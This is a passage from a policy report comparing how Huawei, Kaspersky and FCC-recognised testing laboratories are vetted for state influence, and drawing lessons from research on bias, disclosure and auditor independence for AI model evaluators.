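The centre had settled for a looser goal, binary equivalence, which allows differences as long as they don't matter. This makes more work for the inspector, who has to account for each difference.

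A match proves only where the binary came from. As the board noted, it offers no assurance that the code is secure or well made. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a subtler weakness in 1984. A doctored compiler can insert a back door into every program it builds, so two people who use the same compiler will get the same tainted binary. Building with a second, unrelated compiler helps to expose this. Somebody also has to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier issues an update.

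### What a clean inspection leaves open

The British arrangement was the stronger of the two in most respects, although Kaspersky did better on matching its code to its product.

| | Kaspersky | Huawei in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | Visiting officials and customers, and hired auditors | 38 permanent staff at the end of 2018 |
| Who chose what to examine | Visitors, within what Kaspersky offered | The NCSC, with phone companies and the centre |
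| What the public saw | Mostly the company's own summaries | Detailed yearly reports, often critical |
| Matching code to product | Reviewers could rebuild and compare | Not reliably, as of 2019 |
| Outcome | US sales ban in 2024 | Removal from British 5G networks by 2027 |

Neither company lost its market because an inspector found a back door. Britain had inspected Huawei's products for ten years because of suspicions about the Chinese government, but its decision in July 2020 followed new American sanctions that cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology. The sanctions meant Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts, and the NCSC judged that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk.

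Even a good inspection can leave most of the risk in place, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a product already contains a back door, and that an inspection would find it four times out of five. A clean result lowers the 5% to about 1%, which removes about four-fifths of the present risk. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the supplier will add a back door within five years on its government's orders. The clean result then lowers the total chance of a back door, now or later, from 14.5% to 10.9%, a reduction of only about a quarter.

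Inspecting every update before installing it would also reduce the future risk. A phone company can often wait for that inspection, but antivirus customers need updates quickly to protect them from attacks already under way. This makes Kaspersky the harder case, even though its code was of better quality.

### What would carry over to an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator examines somebody else's product, as the centre in Banbury does. But it may also be under suspicion itself, like Kaspersky, because it gets access to sensitive material and answers to a government.

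Huawei paid for the centre but didn't choose its senior managers or which products to test, and this separation of funding from control is worth copying. An AI developer could pay for an evaluation while an outside board chose the evaluator and approved the plan. That would reduce the kind of dependence on customers seen at Irregular. Putting an intelligence agency in charge, as Britain did, would replace a commercial tie with a government one. A board with members from several countries would probably persuade more readers.

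The independence audit would also transfer easily to AI testing. An auditor could check whether a developer delivered the model late, restricted the tests, cut the budget or edited the report. For an AI evaluator, the audit should also cover independence from governments, which Ernst & Young's did not. The audit would be cheap compared with the testing. The findings from Banbury suggest that it would mostly turn up missing paperwork, but such gaps matter because they make it hard to establish later who decided what.

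As with Huawei's binaries, the AI model that an evaluator tested may not be the one that customers use. A report could include a hash of the model's weights and list the settings and filters used in the test. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check its weights against that hash. Customers of a closed model never see the weights, so they would have to trust the developer or rely on something like hardware attestation. Even a matching hash would not be enough by itself, because the same weights can behave very differently with different instructions or filters.

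Storing test records in a neutral country would help only if the evaluator also stopped staff elsewhere from logging in. Letting outsiders read the evaluator's test software is more useful, because they could spot code that makes a model look weaker than it is, but it wouldn't prevent leaks.

Inspecting an evaluator can't rule out a future government order, so the better protection is to limit what such an order could obtain. An evaluator that deletes transcripts and attack methods when a test ends can't hand them over later. Developers could also keep the model on their own machines and let an evaluator they distrust supply only the test questions. The evaluator would then have to trust the developer to run the test honestly, unless a third party watched.

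The US government barred Kaspersky's software from American computers but exempted its research, so Americans could still buy its reports. Readers could treat an evaluator from a rival country the same way, refusing it access to unreleased models but taking its published results on open-weight models seriously and repeating the most important tests.

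## Ownership limits for testing laboratories

Kaspersky and Huawei fell under suspicion as makers of products. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, applied similar reasoning to the laboratories that test products. It refused to accept results from any laboratory in which a rival government or a blacklisted company holds a stake of 10% or more. In October 2026 it voted to stop accepting results from laboratories in China, whoever owns them.

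### What a disloyal laboratory could do

Phones, routers and other devices that emit radio waves generally need FCC authorisation before anyone can sell them in the United States. Under the stricter of two procedures, a laboratory tests the device, and a certification body reads its report and decides whether to approve the device. Accreditation bodies attest that the laboratories are competent. The 2025 rules cover all three kinds of organisation, about 706 in total, of which 636 are laboratories. Under the simpler procedure, suppliers declare that their own products comply, but they too may no longer rely on a barred laboratory.

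The FCC warned in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) that laboratories, which see confidential designs before a product goes on sale, could pass those designs to a government, overlook banned equipment or falsify measurements. In 2024 the FCC had already acted against a laboratory that apparently belonged to Huawei. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that trusting such a laboratory to keep out banned equipment didn't sound like "a smart bet", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled ‘Bad Labs’*.

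The risk of leaks is a better reason for an ownership rule than the risk of falsified measurements, because retesting can expose a false measurement but cannot reveal that someone has copied a design. Certification bodies already retest samples of the products they have approved. Suppose they retest 5% at random, and a retest always exposes a false report. If a laboratory falsifies 50 reports in a year, there is a 92% chance that the retests will expose at least one. But if it falsifies a single report, as a favour to an intelligence agency, there is a 95% chance that the retests will miss it.

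### Disclosure at 5%, exclusion at 10%

A laboratory must report every owner with 5% or more of its shares or votes, whatever the owner's nationality. It must also certify that no "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs it. The FCC said it would publish the ownership reports on its website. A laboratory that provides false information or none at all loses its recognition.

The FCC did not draw up a new blacklist for this purpose. It borrowed existing ones:

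- its own Covered List, which includes Huawei and ZTE;
- two Commerce Department lists that restrict exports to particular buyers;
- two lists of Chinese military companies, one from the Pentagon and one from the Treasury;
- three Chinese chipmakers that Congress named in a 2022 law;
- companies that the Department of Homeland Security connects with forced labour in Xinjiang;
- the "foreign adversaries" designated by the Commerce Department, which in 2025 were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

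The last entry is the broadest. It includes provincial and city governments, so a testing institute owned by a Chinese city is barred even if the institute itself has never been put on a list.

The FCC chose 10% because other American rules, including those on buying into banks, treat a stake of that size as a sign of influence. A smaller owner can still be in charge, for example through shares with extra votes, so the FCC added a test of control that doesn't depend on percentages. Under this test, an owner controls a laboratory if it has the power, "whether or not exercised", to decide important matters such as the budget, major contracts, senior appointments and the handling of confidential information. That power can come from a board seat, a contract or an informal arrangement.

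Direction is broader still, covering a laboratory that acts at a prohibited entity's request or gets most of its funding from one. A state that paid for 60% of a laboratory's work would therefore disqualify it, even if the state owned no shares in it.

These limits depend on laboratories reporting their ownership truthfully. Accreditation bodies objected that they employ engineers, who can't audit a company's finances. The FCC replied that the accreditation bodies don't have to investigate, although it could hold them responsible for what they should reasonably have known.

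The FCC (2025) published the rules that August and began enforcing the exclusion on 8 September. The certificates and ownership reports started later, because the government's budget office had to review the paperwork first. In April 2026 the FCC relaxed a deadline at the request of Garmin, which makes navigation devices. The deadline for a publicly traded American company is now 30 days after it learns of a new 5% owner, instead of 30 days after the purchase.

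### A state fund two steps away

Few governments would hold shares in a laboratory under their own name. Suppose a Chinese state fund owns 40% of a holding company that owns 20% of a laboratory.

The fund owns 40% of the holding company, which owns 20% of the laboratory, so the fund's share of the laboratory's dividends is 40% × 20% = 8%. If the laboratory pays out $100, the holding company gets $20 and the fund's share of that is $8. At 8%, the laboratory has to report the fund but can keep its recognition.

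Votes don't shrink in the same way, because the holding company casts its whole 20% as a block. If the fund decides how the holding company votes, it controls 20% of the laboratory's votes, twice the limit. The fund could do this without owning a majority of the holding company. If the other shareholders are small and scattered, and only 70% of the holding company's shares are voted, the fund's 40% is 57% of the votes cast. But if a single family owns the other 60%, the fund probably controls none of the laboratory's votes.

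| The fund's position in the holding company | Share of the laboratory's profits | Laboratory votes it controls | Must the laboratory report it? | Is the laboratory barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority investor under a family with 60% | 8% | None, or 8% if multiplied | Yes | No |
| Largest investor, able to choose the board | 8% | 20% | Yes | Yes |

The definition in the FCC's rules has no formula for indirect stakes. It covers "direct or indirect ownership or control of 10% or more" of the shares or votes, and "or control" most naturally covers the whole block of 20%. Some older FCC rules on reporting ownership do have a formula. They multiply the stakes along the chain but count any link that carries actual control as 100%, which also gives 20% here. Including that formula in the definition would have made it clearer to laboratories how to count indirect stakes.

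In the first row, the laboratory would also be barred if the fund could control it in some other way, such as through a contractual right to appoint its director. But a Norwegian fund could own the entire laboratory, and the laboratory would only have to report the ownership, because Norway is not on the lists.

A government could also split its stake. Three of its state companies could hold 4% each, which is 12% together, and all stay below the reporting threshold. The laboratory should count them as one owner and admit that it is barred, but it can do so only if it knows they are connected. A nominee shareholder, like the one at Crypto AG, makes the connection harder to discover.

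### The laboratories that lost recognition

By 30 April 2026 the FCC had withdrawn or denied recognition for 23 laboratories. The order it adopted that day, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (FCC, 2026), lists them, but it lists KSIGN (Guangdong) Testing twice and gives the total as 21 in another passage. *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Proposal Would End Chinese Labs’ Role*, in the newsletter tuzarapost (2026), put the number at 29 by October.

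The barred organisations include CAICT, the state institute that also rates Chinese AI models. The FCC removed these laboratories because of their ties to the state, and the order lists no faulty measurements. The FCC also removed laboratories with Western partners, including UL-CCIC, a joint venture of the American testing company UL, and one of the German company TÜV Rheinland's ventures.

Most laboratories in China kept their recognition under the ownership rule. According to Thubron's *The FCC wants to ban Chinese labs from certifying electronics*, 126 of the 591 recognised laboratories were in mainland China or Hong Kong when the FCC proposed in April 2026 to remove all 126.

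The FCC adopted the wider ban on 29 October (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). From December 2028, it will reject tests from any country that denies equal treatment to American laboratories (The Straits Times, *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*). Chinese laboratories with no state owner can therefore keep testing equipment for the American market for about two more years.

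### How the Pentagon keeps a foreign-owned contractor

The Pentagon has long had a similar problem with companies that do classified work. It calls the problem "foreign ownership, control or influence", and it usually tries to keep working with the affected company.

A company that wants a security clearance fills in a form called the SF 328. On it, the company reports any foreign owners with 5% or more of the voting shares, shares whose real owner is unknown, directors who are not US citizens, foreign debts and contracts, and income from foreign customers. Officials then consider how sensitive the work is and whether the foreign government has a record of spying on the United States. If they find a problem, the company can't get a clearance until it accepts a remedy suited to how much power the foreign owner has over it.

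| Remedy | Typical owner | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A minority owner who can't choose a director | The board formally undertakes to keep the owner away from classified information |
| Security control agreement | An owner with a board seat but without control | At least one independent American director with a clearance joins the board |
| Special security agreement | An owner in control | Independent directors with clearances outnumber the owner's representatives |
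| Proxy agreement | An owner in control | American citizens with clearances take over nearly all the owner's voting rights |

Under a proxy agreement, the owner still gets the profits and has a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the company, but not in daily business. The American subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems works under a special security agreement, which leaves the parent some seats on the board but can limit the subsidiary's access to the most secret material.

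The state fund in the earlier example might need only a board resolution if a family ran the holding company, but a much stronger measure if the fund chose the laboratory's directors. Officials could also reject a Chinese state owner no matter what it offered. The FCC, which lacks this range of remedies, writes to the laboratory and gives it at least 30 days to explain or correct the problem. The owner could presumably sell shares in that time, but it couldn't keep 10% and hand its votes to American proxies.

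A2LA, an American accreditation body, asked for milder penalties and a chance for laboratories to correct ownership problems. TIC Council Americas, a trade association of testing companies, suggested that a 10% stake should trigger disclosure instead of automatic exclusion. The FCC answered that disclosure alone wouldn't exclude any laboratory, and that judging laboratories one by one would mean long reviews and uncertainty for the industry.

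That answer makes sense for hundreds of laboratories that do similar work. It would be less convincing for AI evaluators, because there are so few that officials could examine each one and would find it hard to replace any of them.

Proxies suit a company in Texas, where the staff and computers are under American law and the proxy holders can visit, but they would give little protection at a laboratory in Shenzhen, because Chinese officials could go straight to the engineers. The FCC could reasonably have offered the Pentagon's remedies to laboratories in the United States and allied countries and still excluded the rest.

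### Cost and lost capacity

The FCC estimated that the 2025 paperwork would cost at most $768,768 a year, or $1,056 per organisation. It called other harm to Americans minor and speculative, and it did not count harm to Chinese-controlled laboratories. This seems reasonable for a rule that removed about two dozen laboratories.

Laboratories in China tested 38,491 of the 46,402 products submitted for FCC certification in 2025, or 83%, according to tuzarapost. Laboratories elsewhere tested the other 7,911, so to replace the Chinese ones under the 2028 ban, they would have to do almost six times as much testing as they did that year.

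Thubron puts the price of a basic test at $400 to $1,300 in China and $3,000 to $4,000 in the United States. If every one of the 38,491 products needed one basic test and moved to an American laboratory, the extra cost would be between $65 million and $139 million a year. Cheaper laboratories in other countries would reduce this, while complicated products would raise it. The extra cost would matter little to Apple and Samsung, but it might matter to small manufacturers, which might also have to wait longer for a test.

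The FCC replies that the concentration is itself a danger, because it leaves the United States dependent on a country it doesn't trust. It has given the industry two years to adjust and created a faster queue for new kinds of equipment tested in the United States or in countries with reciprocal agreements. The faster queue is the least objectionable part of the policy, since it builds capacity without excluding anyone. Two years is probably not long enough to replace five-sixths of the testing.

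### Guilt by nationality

A Chinese industry group, the Telecommunication Terminal Industry Forum Association, complained that the 2025 rule was discriminatory. It also argued that laboratories had caused no security incidents and that the lists the FCC borrowed served other purposes. The FCC replied that the lists reflect what expert agencies have found about each entity's conduct, and that it was acting before harm occurred. It did not give an example of a laboratory that had helped a foreign state.

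The complaint about the lists is justified in at least one case. Forced labour is a good reason to refuse a company's goods, but it is weak evidence that the company would falsify a radio measurement. The complaint about nationality is weaker against the 2025 rule, which let privately owned Chinese laboratories carry on. At the time, the FCC wrote that it was "unclear" whether excluding laboratories by location would serve its purpose, but seventeen months later it voted to exclude them on that basis.

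Formally, the new test is whether a country treats American laboratories equally, and China does not. The same test could exclude laboratories in India, which is not a designated adversary but was missing from the FCC's lists of agreements in April 2026. The ban therefore looks partly like trade policy, and Carr has complained about the loss of American testing jobs. Bargaining over trade is legitimate, but a laboratory that loses its recognition under this test has not failed a security check.

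The FCC has a better argument about enforcement. It says that foreign companies have used the rules on serving legal papers abroad to escape its penalties. In 2024 it proposed the maximum fine for a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras that had submitted false certifications. A regulator has a legitimate reason to prefer laboratories it can punish, whether or not any laboratory is involved in spying.

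### Pressure that leaves no trace in the accounts

Police can put pressure on a laboratory's manager even if the state owns no shares in it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told the FCC that Chinese security law makes it impossible for any firm in China to prove its independence. It would also be a mistake to trust a firm only because it passes an ownership test. Irregular has no known government shareholder and would easily pass a 10% test, but that wouldn't show whether its staff are under pressure.

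The FCC partly accepted the point in April 2026. It now requires laboratories to disclose how many of their testing staff work in each location, because a government can pressure people within its borders even when it owns no part of their employer. It also ordered the creation of a confidential channel through which people in the industry can report suspicions. China's market regulator objected that requiring laboratories to disclose locations broke world trade rules against discrimination. The FCC replied that those provisions don't apply to accrediting testers.

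Staff locations are useful to know, but they show only where pressure is possible. The wider ban removes the laboratories most exposed to Chinese pressure, but it also removes laboratories that were never pressured. It still wouldn't prevent pressure on an engineer in California through family in China.

### The home government's influence

The FCC counts US law's power to compel laboratories to answer its questions in American laboratories' favour, but it treats the Chinese government's power to compel laboratories as a danger. Answering a regulator's questions about a radio test is different from secretly handing over a customer's designs. But some American companies can also face secret orders from their own government, and the FCC's rules do not require laboratories to disclose their ties to American agencies.

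This is reasonable for the FCC, because its job is to protect American networks from foreign states. A buyer in Brazil has to worry about both governments and can't use the FCC's approval as proof that a laboratory is independent. The ownership reports would help that buyer more than the blacklist, because they cover every owner with 5% or more, including Americans. But they don't show who pays for a laboratory's work, so they would not reveal that its biggest customer was an American agency.

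## What experiments and data show about nationality, disclosure and pay

The FCC's rules are based on the assumption that a laboratory's owners and location affect how far anyone can trust its results. Researchers have measured effects of this kind in four studies, none of which covered AI evaluators. They looked at whether credit-rating agencies favour their own countries, which cyberattacks security firms report, what advisers do after disclosing a conflict of interest, and how auditors behave when the companies they inspect no longer choose and pay them.

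### Rating agencies and their home countries

A sovereign rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a government is to repay its debts. In *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, Fuchs and Gehring collected monthly ratings of up to 143 countries from January 1990 to June 2013 and converted the letter grades to a 21-point scale, with AAA at the top. The ratings came from nine agencies based in six countries.

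Credit rating agencies can disagree widely. Moody's gave the United States AAA, while Dagong, a Chinese agency, gave it an A, five grades lower. That gap alone doesn't show whether either agency was biased, so Fuchs and Gehring estimated the rating each country would normally get, given its income, growth, debt, past defaults, political stability and similar facts. These facts explained 86% of the variation in ratings. Fuchs and Gehring then checked whether ties between the agency's home country and the rated country explained some of the rest.

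| Tie to the agency's home country | Estimated effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| It is the home country | 0.95 points higher; 1.7 points from September 2008 |
| Its languages are less similar | 0.54 points lower for a gap like that between Chinese and Dutch, seen from the United States (from September 2008) |
| Home-country banks are more exposed to it | 1 point higher for each extra 22% of those banks' foreign exposure (from September 2008) |
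| It buys more of the home country's exports | No clear effect |
| It votes with the home country at the United Nations | No clear effect over the whole period, but a positive one from September 2008 |

The average agency rated its own country almost a full grade too high by its own standards, and was even more generous during the financial crisis. Political alliances mattered less than language. Once Fuchs and Gehring controlled for language, the home-country advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The agencies seem to have favoured countries that felt familiar, whether or not their governments pressured them.

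### Bias or better local knowledge

A home agency might also rate its own country higher because it knows the country better. An agency that knows little about a country has to allow for more bad outcomes, so a cautious one could rate the country lower without any favouritism.

Fuchs and Gehring tested this explanation in several ways. If agencies knew their own countries better, they should have been the first to change those ratings, but they seemed to react more slowly than foreign agencies. A local office should have made an unfamiliar language less of a handicap, but it made no clear difference for the three big American agencies or for Feri, a German one. The effect of language also barely changed when Fuchs and Gehring allowed for how much information each country publishes.

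Fuchs and Gehring added survey data on how much Germans trusted people from each country to their analysis of Feri's ratings for a limited set of European countries. Countries that Germans trusted more got higher ratings, and the effect of language became smaller and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that analysts probably see the same risks more optimistically when a country is familiar.

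This is plausible, but the trust test covers only one agency, and nobody outside an agency can observe everything it knows. The study also compared ratings with how agencies treated other countries, and did not check which governments later defaulted. It therefore shows that agencies were inconsistent, but not quite that the favoured ratings were wrong.

An AI evaluator could have the same bias without taking orders from anyone, and limiting state ownership wouldn't remove it. Benchmark scores come from a fixed rule, so the bias would probably affect them less than written judgements about how worrying the scores are. Rating agencies also leave room for judgement, since a committee can depart from the analysts' first proposal. Even a shift of one grade on a 21-grade scale can move a country across the line between junk and investment grade. A similar shift could matter for an AI model that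 is close to the point where its developer would add stronger safeguards.

### Which cyberattacks security firms report

An evaluator can also mislead the public by what it chooses to examine, even if everything it publishes is accurate. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, looked for this in public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. They compared 629 reports by commercial security firms with 71 by independent research centres.

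They suspected that the firms neglected attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and non-profit groups. Public reports are largely advertising for a firm's private reports and protection services, which governments, armies and big companies can afford but activists usually can't.

The counts fit this suspicion. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13%, discussed attacks on civil society, and 22 made them the main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. Meanwhile, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

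The firms sometimes had evidence of civil society targets but left them out of their reports. One report on a hacking group listed a web domain containing "tibetnews" among its technical clues, but didn't mention that the group might be targeting Tibetans. Civil society made up 36% of the targets in one phishing campaign by APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, and 21% in another, yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned such victims.

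When the commercial reports named a state behind an attack on civil society, it was usually a rival of the United States. They attributed 18 campaigns to China, 11 to Russia and 6 to Iran, together 88% of the total. The independent reports attributed 6 campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

The study can't establish that the 88% reflects American government influence. China, Russia and Iran may carry out a large share of these attacks. Most of the firms are in North America, so they may also write about the countries their customers fear most. Governments are among those customers and could shape the coverage just by buying protection against their rivals. Separating these explanations would require comparing firms from different countries and with different amounts of government business. Maschmeyer and colleagues didn't make that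 comparison, and they say their data don't allow a causal analysis.

Nobody has a complete list of cyberattacks to compare the reports with. The study acknowledges that the independent centres are an imperfect comparison because they look for attacks on civil society. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, so he has an interest in showing that commercial firms overlook what it finds, but the data are public and anyone can check the counts.

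Selective reporting can badly mislead readers even when every report is true. Suppose a rival country and an allied one each carry out 100 attacks, and firms report half of the rival's but only a tenth of the ally's. Readers will see 50 attacks by the rival and 10 by the ally, and may conclude that the rival carried out 83% of the attacks.

AI evaluators face similar choices about which models and dangers to test, and CAISI's concentration on Chinese models raises the same question. Paying customers may want tests for hacking more than tests for harms to people who can't commission an evaluation. But the AI field is much smaller than the security industry, so it should be easier to list what nobody has tested.

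### How disclosure made advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah noted in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. The best-known critics of disclosure are Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, who tested it in an experiment with jars of coins, described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

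The experiment involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

One group of advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and the other earned more when it was too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses read a note in large type, directly below the advice, explaining how the adviser was paid. The rest got no warning. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

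| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by only about $2.50, which could have been due to chance. They made larger errors and earned 21% less than estimators who got no disclosure. The increase in error was statistically significant, but the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

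Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been told of the conflict.

The estimators struggled to ignore a number they had already seen, a familiar problem in psychology. Cain describes another experiment, in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

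The coin experiment was flawed because the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. That is why the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right even though the individual guesses were further off. A follow-up with 261 people used houses near the campus, which participants could judge better, and kept the same pairs together for four rounds. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on what people earned.

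### When disclosure does help

Later research limits this result but does not overturn it. In nearly all the early experiments, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. In work announced by Carnegie Mellon University, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers avoid it, and found that having to disclose a conflict could lead them to turn it down. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation and competition to the coin experiment. They found that disclosure could still make matters worse, and suggested that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

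Readers can also learn to discount biased advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. Outside the laboratory, *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) found signs that medical researchers cite papers less when the authors disclose ties to drug companies. Such researchers are experts who can compare a paper with others on the same subject.

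Other findings are less encouraging. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2012) showed that people may trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, for instance to avoid seeming to accuse the adviser. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure looks best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain has spent much of his career on the failures of disclosure, so his scepticism isn't surprising, but the objection is reasonable because real bias is often unintentional and hard to spot.

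The readers of an AI evaluation are more like those medical researchers than like the students in the jar experiments. They can ask other specialists, and few will feel awkward about rejecting a report from a company they have never met. Evaluators also have reputations to protect. The advisers who exaggerated in the experiments earned more for a particular answer, an incentive that is closer to a firm's dependence on its customers than to a founder's past military service.

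Disclosure should work differently for different kinds of state ties. An evaluator can turn down a government contract to avoid reporting it, but it can't easily change its home country or its founders' pasts. For those ties, disclosure can only inform readers, who still have to decide how much to discount the finding. The experiments suggest that most readers will misjudge this unless they also see a result from someone without the tie.

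### Auditors whom the plant no longer chose

The study from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, tested a more thorough remedy. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Dishonest auditors could lose their certificates, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings.

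Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010, and the new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
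- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning;
- in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors often underreported pollution. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it in repeat checks. A suspicious 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

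Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution at the plants also fell, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

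These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a report that a reading is within the limit, assuming auditors never failed a reading that really was. Under the old system, about 44% of all readings were really above the limit, and auditors passed 29 of those 44 percentage points, or about 65% of the readings they should have failed. That gives a ratio of 1.5, so a passing report gave the regulator almost no evidence that the reading was within the limit. Under the new system, auditors passed about 14% of the readings they should have failed, which raises the ratio to about 7 and makes a passing report fairly strong evidence.

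Duflo and colleagues tested the package as a whole, so they can't say how much of this came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat checks. They think the parts depend on one another, since repeat checks do little if auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency, and random assignment doesn't help much when the fee is too low to cover the work. The evidence for the accuracy bonus is separate but weaker. Auditors' readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, but no comparison group had the other three parts without it.

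The regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. The permanent version included random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks by academics. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the reform. The accuracy bonus isn't on 3ie's list of the changes, so the regulator probably adopted a slightly different version from the one the researchers had tested.

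Of the four results, this one applies best to conflicts of interest over pay in AI evaluation, because AI developers also choose and pay their testers. But a second AI evaluator needs access to the same version of the model, and perhaps the same harness, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney two weeks later with standard equipment. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms that could do similar work, while a lottery among a handful of AI evaluators might assign a test of biological weapons knowledge to specialists in hacking.

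The experiment didn't test state ties. A central pool run by a government would reduce the developer's influence but increase the state's. Random assignment also protects better against slanted reports than against leaks. Suppose a state secretly controls one of ten evaluators, and a lottery assigns one evaluator to each of 20 new models. The state can slant only about two of the 20 reports, and it can't choose which. But its evaluator has an 88% chance of handling at least one of the models, which may be enough if the state mainly wants to steal secrets.

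### How to measure the effect in AI evaluators

A direct experiment is possible with open-weight models. The organisers would recruit evaluators from several countries, including the United States and China, and plant weaknesses in a set of models. They would then tell each evaluator that a given model came from the evaluator's own country, a rival country or an unnamed developer, choosing the label at random. The evaluators would have to agree beforehand that some labels might be false.

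Since the same model would carry different labels, any consistent difference in the reports would come from the label. The organisers should record the scores, the written verdict and any finding the evaluator left out, because bias might affect one and not the others. They could also vary who pays. In half of the tests, a mock developer would choose and pay the evaluator. In the rest, a lottery would assign the evaluator, a central pool would pay, and repeat checks would test the results. Testing those last three measures separately would show which of them matters, a question the Gujarat study left open. A cheaper experiment could give readers the same report with and without a note on the evaluator's state ties, and see whether they discount it by a sensible amount.

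The main obstacle is finding enough evaluators. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias half as large as the normal spread between reports, the organisers would need about 63 reports under each of two labels. Ten evaluators would have to write about 13 each, and ten people would still be too few to show much about evaluators in general. A model's answers to political questions, for example, can also reveal its origin, so the tests would have to stick to subjects such as programming.

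Such an experiment would measure everyday favouritism and the effect of pay. It would be much less likely to reveal an evaluator that a government secretly controls, because the government would have no reason to use that control on a practice model.

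## Disclosure and independence rules proposed for AI evaluators

AI developers still choose and pay most of their evaluators, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there. Since late 2025 several groups have proposed rules to change this, and some American states have passed laws. The proposals and laws contain fairly detailed rules on money but much less about governments, and a few of the proposals would give a government more control over evaluators than it has now.

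### What an evaluator may own and earn

The earliest of these rules is AEF-1, a standard dated December 2025 from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the forum's founding members, which include Transluce, which tests AI models, and RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

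Under AEF-1, people should step aside from an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company being evaluated. Brundage and colleagues report that the standard also rules out pay that depends on the result, and that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. According to Adan and colleagues, the standard also requires that evaluators have at least open-ended access to query the model, enough time and computing power for exploratory tests, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results.

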